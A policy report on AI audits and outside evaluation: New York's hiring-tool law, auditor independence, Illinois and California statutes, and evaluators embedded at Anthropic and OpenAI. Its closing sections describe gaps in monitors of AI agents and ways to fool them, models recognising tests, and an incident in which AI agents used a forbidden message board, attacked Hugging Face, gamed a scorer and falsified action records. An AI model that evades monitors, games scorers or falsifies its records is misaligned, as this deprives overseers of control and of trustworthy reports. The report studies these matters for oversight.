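Wright and colleagues had attributed the weak enforcement partly to the law, which they read as giving the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that the department could act without a complaint but rarely did. The law's text partly supports both views. It allows the city's lawyers to go to court over any violation without a complaint, but it contains no express power to inspect an employer's tools or records.

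The fines are modest too. A first violation carries a fine of at most $500, and later ones can reach $1,500, with each day of unlawful use counted separately. In 2022 the department proposed a $375 penalty for a first violation, a quarter of what it proposed in the same schedule for selling foie gras. Wright and colleagues calculate that continuous violation could in theory cost an employer up to $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, so an employer with a bad audit might find it cheaper to risk the fine than to publish the evidence.

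In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations that doesn't rely on complaints, and it would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

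In 2026 the department got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, from the Federal Trade Commission, and more funding and staff, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale. The firm expects more aggressive enforcement. But the department is responsible for many other consumer and labour rules, and an August legal summary by Cunningham and Witt (2026) still presented the Comptroller's audit as the significant development under Local Law 144. A new statute, the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change private employers' duties.

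### Why so few employers posted audits

Some employers broke the law. Auditors interviewed for a companion study to *Null Compliance* said that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to post the audits. The interviews don't show how common this was.

A narrow law could explain many of the missing audits without any wrongdoing. If few employers let a tool outweigh everything else, few have anything to post. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' follow-up, 23 said the law did not apply to them. This partly supports that explanation, although employers with something to hide were probably less likely to reply. Gerchick and colleagues note that they found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. The comparison is weak evidence of non-compliance because some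 of that software may do little more than store applications.

The 14 audits from 267 employers could reflect very different compliance rates. If 27 of those employers used tools the law covers, about half complied. If 160 did, fewer than one in ten complied. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it.

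The evidence of weak enforcement is much stronger, since the Comptroller tested the complaint system directly and repeated the department's own review. Better enforcement could also help settle how many of the employers that posted nothing are exempt. The department could pick 50 of them and ask each how it weighs a tool's output, which would give a rough estimate. Some might refuse to answer, and the city might have to go to court, but even then it would learn more than it would from another search of careers pages.

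### Whether an assessment changed or stopped a system

None of these studies documents a system that an agency or employer changed or stopped because of what an assessment found. The closest case in New York is an employer that told Wright and colleagues it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city. The law changed that employer's behaviour through the duty to audit rather than through an audit's findings.

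In Canada, the peer reviewers of the visa tool suggested experimenting with more complex models, but the immigration department kept its decision trees because they are easier to explain. The review at least led the department to give a public reason for a design choice, which is one of the benefits Selbst expects from assessments.

Assessments may still have had effects that left no public trace. A vendor that expects an audit might fix a low ratio before the auditor arrives, and a Canadian official might drop a plan after seeing that it would reach level IV. Such changes are hard to detect from the published documents. When Gerchick and colleagues compared audits of the same tools from 2023 and 2024, they often had no version number or similar information, so they could not tell whether a ratio differed because the vendor had changed the tool or because different people had applied.

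## Who appoints, pays and approves the auditor

New York City requires an independent audit of certain hiring tools but leaves the employer to find the auditor. Most laws on outside audits work this way, so the auditor judges an organisation that decides whether to rehire it. A large field experiment on factory pollution in India shows how much this conflict of interest can matter. Legislators writing rules for AI have so far adopted few of the measures that worked there.

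### How a client can influence an auditor without asking

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $20,000 a year from auditing the hiring tool, and a client that rehires it usually stays for five more years. Being rehired is then worth about $100,000. If a critical report lowers the chance of that from 90% to 50%, it costs the auditor $40,000 on average, twice its profit on this year's audit. The auditor can work this out without any threat from the client.

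Auditing the hiring tool involves many small judgements, such as how to treat applicants whose sex is unknown, or whether a ratio of 0.78 could be due to chance. An auditor who depends on the client may resolve each doubt in the client's favour while sincerely believing the report is fair.

Even if no auditor changes its findings to please a client, a company can gain by choosing among auditors. Suppose four competent auditors disagree about borderline tools, and each has an independent 50% chance of passing a particular one. If the company picks an auditor at random, the tool has a 50% chance of passing. If the company can find out in advance what each auditor would conclude, the tool fails only when all four would fail it, so its chance of passing rises to 94%.

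A company might learn how strict an auditor is from the auditor's earlier reports, discussions about method or a trial audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's summary of SB 315, suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the first compulsory one, to find and fix problems. That is sensible, but a trial would also show the developer how strict an auditor is before officially appointing it.

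An auditor that also sells other services to a client has more income to lose if it displeases that client. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from other services to it. Andersen approved accounts that concealed much of Enron's debt, and the company collapsed the following year.

Many organisations that assess AI are small, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that this leaves them vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they evaluate. But in a comment under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research wrote that the organisation doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers and would survive losing them. Such an assessor can risk annoying a developer, but a developer that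 chooses its own auditor can still pick a different one.

### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to get an environmental audit every year, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. The state already licensed the auditors and limited how many consecutive years each could work for the same plant. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

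The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants. About half stayed in the old system. For the others, the researchers made several changes together:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant could not withhold it.
- Other technical staff repeated some of the auditors' pollution readings at randomly chosen plants.
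- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate, judged by the repeat checks.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat checks showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many of them had written down a number that would pass.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so it is unlikely that the new system merely attracted more honest people.

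The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants in the old system. If emissions were normally distributed, that drop would move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. The average effect was modest, but the reductions came mostly from the dirtiest plants, where they were most useful.

Because the researchers changed several things together, they could not cleanly separate their effects. A government that copies only the random assignment, or only the repeat checks, can't assume it will get the same result. The experiment also gives reason not to rely mainly on licensing, since Gujarat's auditors were licensed when they were reporting 7% instead of 59%.

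### How much of this applies to AI

The experiment applies most directly to hiring tools, because New York has many employers, the law prescribes the calculation, and a second auditor could recalculate the ratios from the same applicant records. The city could charge each employer a standard fee, assign auditors at random and recheck one audit in ten. It doesn't currently know which employers use the tools the law covers, so it would need to find that out first.

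Such a scheme is harder to apply to frontier developers because there are few of them and few people qualified to audit them. Random assignment could still work with a small pool. If a lottery among three eligible auditors decides who does next year's audit, the current auditor has a one-in-three chance of returning whether its report was harsh or friendly, so the developer can't reward a friendly report by reappointing the auditor. However, a new auditor may need months to understand a company's systems. A single non-renewable three-year term would make this happen less often and still leave the auditor with no contract to protect.

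Repeat checks are a bigger difficulty. Two technicians who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, and if they don't, one of them has probably made a mistake or cheated. Two auditors who ask whether a developer has adequate protection against theft of its model may disagree honestly, so a regulator that paid auditors for agreeing with each other might just encourage them to give conventional answers. A second team could still repeat part of the work, by rerunning the safety tests or checking whether the documents the first team cites exist and support its conclusions.

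Gujarat's plants also had to keep their pollution within a legal limit, and an honest report could lead the regulator to punish a plant that exceeded it. This probably explains why some plants cut their pollution. New York's hiring law sets no ratio that an employer must reach, so more honest audits there might make the published figures more accurate without changing the hiring tools.

Responsibility for paying the auditor is probably the easiest part to transfer away from developers. *SB 813* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, which suggests government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. Illinois already has something similar on a small scale. According to Levi and colleagues, its emergency management agency may charge large frontier developers a proportional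 share of the law's administrative costs. Adding auditors' fees to that charge would require new legislation, but the state would already have a way to collect the money.

### Four laws compared

Existing laws leave most of the choice with the company. The table compares the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, with the Illinois law and the two that California's governor signed on 9 September 2026.

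| | Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | The largest platforms and search engines, every year | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody | Nobody, but it regulates audits of compliance with state law |
| Who selects the auditor | The platform | The developer | Whoever wants an assessment | Whoever wants or needs an audit |
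| Who pays | The platform | The developer | The assessed party may, at market rates | Usually the client, at a reasonable rate |
| Who approves the auditor | Nobody in advance | Nobody in advance | A state agency, which designates verifiers | A state agency, which keeps a register |
| What the auditor examines | Compliance with the Act and voluntary codes | Compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks | The risks of an AI system or model | Internal controls needed to comply with state law |
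| What the public sees | The report and the platform's response, with confidential parts removed | A summary and a redacted report | No duty to publish individual results | No duty to publish the report |

The Digital Services Act requires audits of services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It is not an AI law, but the audits cover the algorithms that recommend posts and videos, and the law firm Cooley (2026) cites them as a parallel to the Illinois audits. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is fully positive, the auditor must also recommend changes, and the platform then has a month to adopt a report that says how it will carry them out or why it won't.

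To protect auditors who depend on their clients, Article 37 bans fees tied to the audit's result. An auditing firm can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it. These rules would have barred an arrangement much like Andersen's at Enron. But a firm can audit the same platform for up to ten years in a row, so a platform can still offer or withhold many years of future audits.

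### What an Illinois auditor certifies

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the work, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. In the earlier example, an honest report was expensive for the auditor because it meant losing future work, not the current fee.

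The auditor works for the developer under contract. This makes it a second-party auditor in Data & Society's classification, although the law uses the term "third party".

The scope of the audit also limits what a clean report can mean. The developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it handles catastrophic risks, and the auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied with that part of the law. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audits confirm compliance with companies' own standards. Suppose one developer promises to test each new model for biological risks for two months, and another promises two days. If both keep their promises, both could receive the same favourable conclusion. The law requires each framework to cover certain subjects, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and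 risks from internal use, but the developer chooses the thresholds.

Such an audit still has some value. A developer that publishes a framework and then ignores it would have to deceive its auditor as well as the public. The auditor must describe any material deviation from the framework, the reason for it and the methods used in the audit. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. A named lead auditor signs the result, putting their own reputation at risk.

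The developer controls the public version of the report, within limits. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state also receives the redacted copy, and the law's provision for access on request refers to a redacted version too. So an official who suspects a developer of blacking out an embarrassing passage may not be able to use this provision to demand the original.

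### What California did and did not require

The signed law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a category of approved assessor called an independent verification organisation. By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how to choose these verifiers and when to suspend them. It must consider an applicant's technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it would assess. The agency must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

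The law expressly does not require anyone to hire a verifier. If a developer does hire one, it may pay "reasonable market rates", provided that neither the payment nor its amount depends on the results. The limit to market rates may prevent a developer from buying a verifier's goodwill with an inflated fee, but it doesn't ensure that the fee covers serious work, because the market rate may be too low if most buyers would prefer an easy audit. In Gujarat, plants often paid less than a thorough audit would have cost, presumably because many of them wanted the certificate more than the measurements.

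Because hiring a verifier is voluntary, a company that expects a bad result can choose not to hire one. Outsiders can infer little from that choice, just as they can infer little from a company not publishing test results. The agency can suspend verifiers whose conflicts of interest impair their independence. Each verifier must also report every year on its methods and relevant changes in its funding, but it does not have to report what it found at each client.

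AB 1405 regulates the auditors themselves. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 anyone who sells or conducts an audit of AI controls needed for compliance with California law must first register with the same agency. A registered auditor may not check its own work, or assign to an audit anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond.

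The 2025 version of the bill would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. The signed law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a frontier developer could therefore write it a favorable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

The auditor must give the client a report that includes the evidence behind the results and any important gaps in access. But the law does not require either of them to publish it, nor does it require anyone to have an audit. The committee's July 2026 analysis found that California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent audits of AI systems or models. Earlier versions of several bills, including SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, contained such a requirement, but legislators removed it.

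Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research and advocacy group, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". The two laws may matter more for making later compulsory audits possible than for their immediate effects. A legislature that wants such audits will have a register to refer to, and could let the state assign auditors from it.

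### Proposals for a wider audit system

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and co-authors compared audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental regulation. They concluded that requiring audits of algorithms would probably not be enough to make anyone accountable, because the result depends on the institutions around the auditor. Their design addresses several stages:

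1. People report harms to a national incident system, which helps identify the AI systems that most need an audit.
2. An oversight body accredits auditors and checks their conduct.
3. Qualified outsiders get access to the system and legal protection while they examine it.
4. The findings lead to disclosure and to some response from the company.

The incident system would reduce a company's control in a way that none of the four laws does. If 300 rejected carers complained about the hiring tool, their complaints could put it on the list for an audit, and the auditor could use them to decide what to examine.

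The second stage resembles what the United States did after Enron. In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Those companies still pay their own auditors, so supporters of the Illinois model can reasonably argue that a client-paid system is workable. But that argument relies on someone inspecting the auditors, and Illinois has the client pay the auditor without providing a comparable inspector. Financial auditors also have detailed accounting rules to apply, and investors can sue them.

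*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by former OpenAI policy research lead Miles Brundage and others, focuses on the most capable models. It proposes that outside auditors verify developers' claims about safety and security, and judge their systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper argues that publishing more information would not be enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. An auditor could examine those details privately and publish overall conclusions.

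They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence a reader should place in an audit. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they verify continuously and use methods meant to hold up even if the company tries to deceive them. The levels would make it harder for a developer to advertise a brief review as a deep investigation.

This addresses a different weakness from the one in Gujarat. An assurance level describes how thoroughly an auditor looked, but a thorough auditor can still hesitate to upset a client. The proposal also calls for independent auditors and for the number of audit providers to grow quickly without a loss of quality. These aims may conflict, because the people best able to audit a frontier developer have often worked for one or hope to.

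### Is the field ready for compulsory audits?

The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and three technology trade associations opposed AB 1405. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they called the field of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and enough resources for complex audits. They argued that auditors' independence wasn't enough, because companies, courts and the public also need a standard for judging an auditor's report.

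Others with different interests agree with much of this. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance, the wider business of checking AI systems, as fragmented and largely ad hoc. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. James and Chase Malackowski, who founded an AI assurance company and so stand to gain from a larger market, make a similar complaint about Illinois in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026). They point out that the state's law requires "demonstrated competence" but provides no licence, register or disciplinary board. Large accounting firms know how to audit an organisation but have not yet built expertise in frontier models into their methods, while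 specialist laboratories understand the models but don't usually certify compliance.

Legislative staff had answered an earlier version of the objection, from the Business Software Alliance, in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025). They replied that many AI auditing firms already existed, largely because New York City had created demand for them. This shows that a legal duty can create a supply of auditors, but not that their work is good. One of the New York auditors, for example, tested a hiring tool with scores from a random number generator.

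The staff also gave a better reply, noting that developers' tests of their own systems are just as unregulated, so refusing outside audits until standards exist leaves the public with tests that are no more standardised and are less independent. The Alliance recommended impact assessments as a more workable alternative, but the company being assessed often carries these out itself. Starting audits too soon is still risky, because people may trust a poor audit more than a company's own word.

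Supporters also argued that the lack of rules for auditors is a reason to pass a law that supplies some. TechEquity Action, an advocacy group, wrote in a letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) that a new field "needs structure and standards to grow". AB 1405 now includes rules on conflicts of interest, competence and misconduct, which meets part of the Chamber's objection. It does not settle how to audit a model, since it requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The Chamber was still listed as an opponent on 25 August 2026, but legislators added most of the stricter rules that day, so the listing may not reflect its view of the final text.

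A 2024 US government report, quoted in the same Senate analysis, suggests that until auditors have an agreed standard to follow, they should show their work so that others can evaluate it. Illinois partly does this by requiring the auditor to describe its methods in a report that the developer must publish, though with redactions. Under AB 1405 the auditor shows its work only to the client, so a weak audit could go unnoticed unless someone complains to the agency. California's register also isn't due until 2029, a year after Illinois developers must start hiring auditors.

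## What outside evaluators can see inside AI companies

Outside evaluators can judge only what a developer lets them see. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some evaluators desks and access to internal systems, though no law requires them to.

### Four levels of access

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What this can show | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send prompts to a finished model | Whether the model can do the tasks the evaluator tries | How the model behaves inside the company |
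| Model internals | Examine the model's calculations, retrain it or test earlier versions | Whether it hides an ability or recognises tests | What staff use it for, and who checks its work |
| Documents | Read private reports and put questions to staff | Whether the developer's evidence supports its claims | Whether that evidence is complete |
| Employee-like access | Test live systems, search records and talk to staff | Whether safeguards work in daily use | Anything outside the agreed scope |

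An evaluator could query the hiring tool to find out whether a career gap lowers a score, but would have to visit the supermarket chain to learn whether recruiters ever overrule the tool.

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 mainly by querying it (METR, 2026). METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved. METR didn't have enough hard tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, and based this judgment partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

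Evaluators who can only send queries may also be unable to test a model's final version. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed six hours of expert work to find a general way round the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final safeguards. Developers can also see an evaluator's queries and could then train the model to pass. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports on a method that prevents this, and quotes Google DeepMind researchers: "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

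Access to internals and earlier versions helps evaluators assess models that recognise tests. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 in which the rate at which the model wrote about being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. A later model might recognise tests without writing so, which would make its good behaviour weak evidence. Reading a model's reasoning can also help. In tests by METR, monitors caught 80% of bad behaviour on average when they could read the reasoning, compared with 52% when they could not.

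METR worked from documents when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with this kind of access can spot weak arguments but has to trust the company for most of the facts.

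Those facts can be accurate but misleading. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its internal AI agents' activity. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests during which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Someone who read only the percentage would have had no reason to ask about those tests, but an evaluator with access to the live system could have checked what the monitors covered.

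### What the EU's code of practice asks for

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety and security chapter requires independent evaluation of the most capable models, in addition to the developer's own tests.

The code allows two exceptions. A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the full process. It may also go ahead without them if it searched early, for example through a public call, and still could not appoint anyone qualified. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

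The second exception is understandable, because few organisations can do this work. But a developer might fail to find a qualified evaluator because it offers unattractive terms. The developer also makes the first judgement about whether either exception applies. Because the duty concerns evaluations of models, a developer could fulfil it without showing anyone how it supervises its own AI agents.

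### How an embedded assessment could work

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee who assesses the same risks, and they usually work in the developer's offices. Other industries have long had something similar. Charnock and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and that a banking regulator keeps staff permanently at banks with assets above $500 billion. Unlike those inspectors, who work for the state, evaluators at AI companies are there at the company's invitation.

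Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to examine live systems, talk to staff and read documents, checking each source against the others. An evaluator might read in a company document that staff promptly review every serious alert, ask an engineer how long that takes, and then set off a harmless alert and time the response. Charnock and colleagues would start with three subjects: how the company monitors its AI agents, what it lets the agents access, and whether its models behave as intended throughout training and use.

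Short of the continuous presence they prefer, they compare four ways to time a visit:

| Timing | Who or what sets the date | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the developer's discretion | The developer, with the evaluator's agreement | Easy to arrange, so useful for trying out a new kind of assessment | The developer may invite evaluators when it expects a good result |
| Periodic | A calendar, such as every three months | Evaluators can check whether earlier problems remain | Staff can prepare, and new problems can arise between visits |
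| After an event | An agreed trigger, such as an incident or new permissions for AI agents | Evaluators look when the risk has changed | The developer usually has to report the event, and the harm may already have happened |
| Unannounced | The evaluator, within an agreed period | Evaluators are more likely to see normal practice | Vetting and secure access are hard to arrange at short notice |

Unannounced visits help most with things that staff could change if warned, such as their own habits. They add less when the evidence is a year of computer logs that nobody can easily alter.

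A visit of fixed length lets both sides plan, but the evaluator may have to leave with questions unanswered. A flexible visit ends when the evaluator has finished certain tests or gathered enough evidence, though the two sides may disagree about what is enough. Continuous presence avoids gaps between visits and the work of setting up each one, but it occupies scarce evaluators and gives them time to grow close to the people they assess.

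Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators agree on the terms before work starts, since a developer might otherwise restrict access once an evaluator finds something worrying. The developer would grant requests for more information by default and give a specific reason for any refusal. Evaluators would disclose conflicts of interest, keep control of what they write and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

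The public might learn nothing about an evaluators' visit, learn only that it happened, or get a summary or a detailed report. Saying only that a visit happened could mislead people into thinking the evaluators found nothing wrong. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend detailed reports at least once a quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and would have to publish its response.

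They also discuss an exit clause that would let the developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that the visit happened. The clause might persuade more companies to take part, but a company would gain most from using it when the findings were worst. Outsiders would at least know that a report existed, so they could reasonably treat the decision to withhold it as a bad sign.

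Serious findings would go to a named senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body if the response was inadequate. In exceptional cases they would go to a government body, though Charnock and colleagues concede that this step may be hard to establish while assessments are voluntary.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026 David Rein of METR spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and restrict its own AI agents. According to METR's account (2026), Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available for questions. He found several vulnerabilities, including gaps in what the monitors covered and ways to fool them. Anthropic fixed one of the vulnerabilities within 24 hours.

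None of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in the risk report Anthropic had published. Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but not every attack.

Rein also tested whether Anthropic's models could have found such weaknesses themselves. He gave them 16 good and 16 bad ideas for getting round the company's controls and asked which were which. The best model got 59% right, little better than guessing, while a human specialist scored about 90% on 12 of the questions. This is reassuring only for now, because Rein wrote that much of his confidence in the monitoring depended on the models not knowing how it worked.

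His finding gives developers a good reason to keep some details secret, because a full public description of the weaknesses could end up in a later model's training data. METR gave its 26-page report to Anthropic and showed a redacted version to some of its own staff. The public learned little until METR published more detailed findings in May.

The exercise involved one person and covered only some of the company's systems. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee also found new vulnerabilities.

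### Six days at OpenAI

The earlier visit to OpenAI, in July and August, followed the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how to trick the automated scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions.

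The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They spent six because OpenAI twice invited them back to deal with gaps in the data. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by whether an agent had used the message board. Some transcripts were in both sets, so the total was about 1,300.

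To check whether their data was missing many agents, the investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, though small parts of most transcripts were missing. Outsiders who rely on a company's selection of records can use the same kind of check.

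They also had 1.2 million entries from the message board, far more than three people could read, so AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis. OpenAI provided the computing for this, worth about $400,000, for free. The agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. About 5% of the agents in the incident had also been running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

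The evaluators worked on site but could not see everything an employee might. They interviewed nine researchers but could not search OpenAI's systems directly. They also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers.

OpenAI set the dates under investigation and agreed to seven questions, including one it had asked to add. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how well it had investigated the incident or whether its planned fixes would work. A regulator would probably have wanted to know those things. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account, so nobody independent had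 checked its claims about matters outside their investigation.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's new arrangements

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced an arrangement with outside evaluators that is meant to last. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has started giving a METR team employee-like access, and also names the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations.

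| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | A separate agreed scope for each assessor |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
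| How long it lasts | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |

Dmytro Syzov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) quotes some of Anthropic's terms. Anthropic may redact customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, among other things. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

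OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will investigate whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. Apollo insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. That right already seems to matter, because EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported in December that those limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

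In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilots fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. He thinks the pilots may satisfy companies' weaker promise, made in a White House accord, to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Both companies' arrangements are voluntary. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but even these would not oblige a developer to keep embedded evaluators. Anthropic could end its ongoing arrangement, and OpenAI could let its pilots expire. Either decision would probably attract bad publicity, which gives the evaluators some protection, but less than a bank examiner has.

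### More access and more redactions

METR's autumn reports on Anthropic show that more access can mean less publication. The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or blocked it, but removed nothing.

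In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had seen extensive private data for the assessment, but it reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster.

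For that report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories in its October announcement. METR's next reports should show whether the narrower terms apply in practice.

Readers could see METR's conclusions despite the redactions, even where METR disagreed with the company, but they had to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but says that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

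### Security, staff time and dependence on the host

Developers worry that evaluators will leak trade secrets. An evaluator on site may overhear a conversation about an unreleased product, and employees may tell someone at the next desk more than they would put in writing. But Charnock and colleagues argue that showing someone a sensitive system on a company laptop can be safer than giving them access over the internet. Companies can also log what evaluators look at, stop them from taking copies, and temporarily bar them from joining a competitor.

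The work also takes up employees' time, as the nine interviews at OpenAI suggest. But OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had caused it "great cost and delays" and temporarily slowed its model development. An assessment that prevents even one such incident could justify many weeks of staff time. The burden may be heavier for the evaluators, because there are so few of them.

Evaluators' dependence on the company for access is a harder problem. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be a real check because it has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and because Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

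METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, so the usual worry that fees could bias an evaluator doesn't apply there. But an evaluator whose research depends on access to a company still has a reason to avoid offending it. Evaluators could reduce this risk of bias by rotating staff, as auditors can, and by having colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings.

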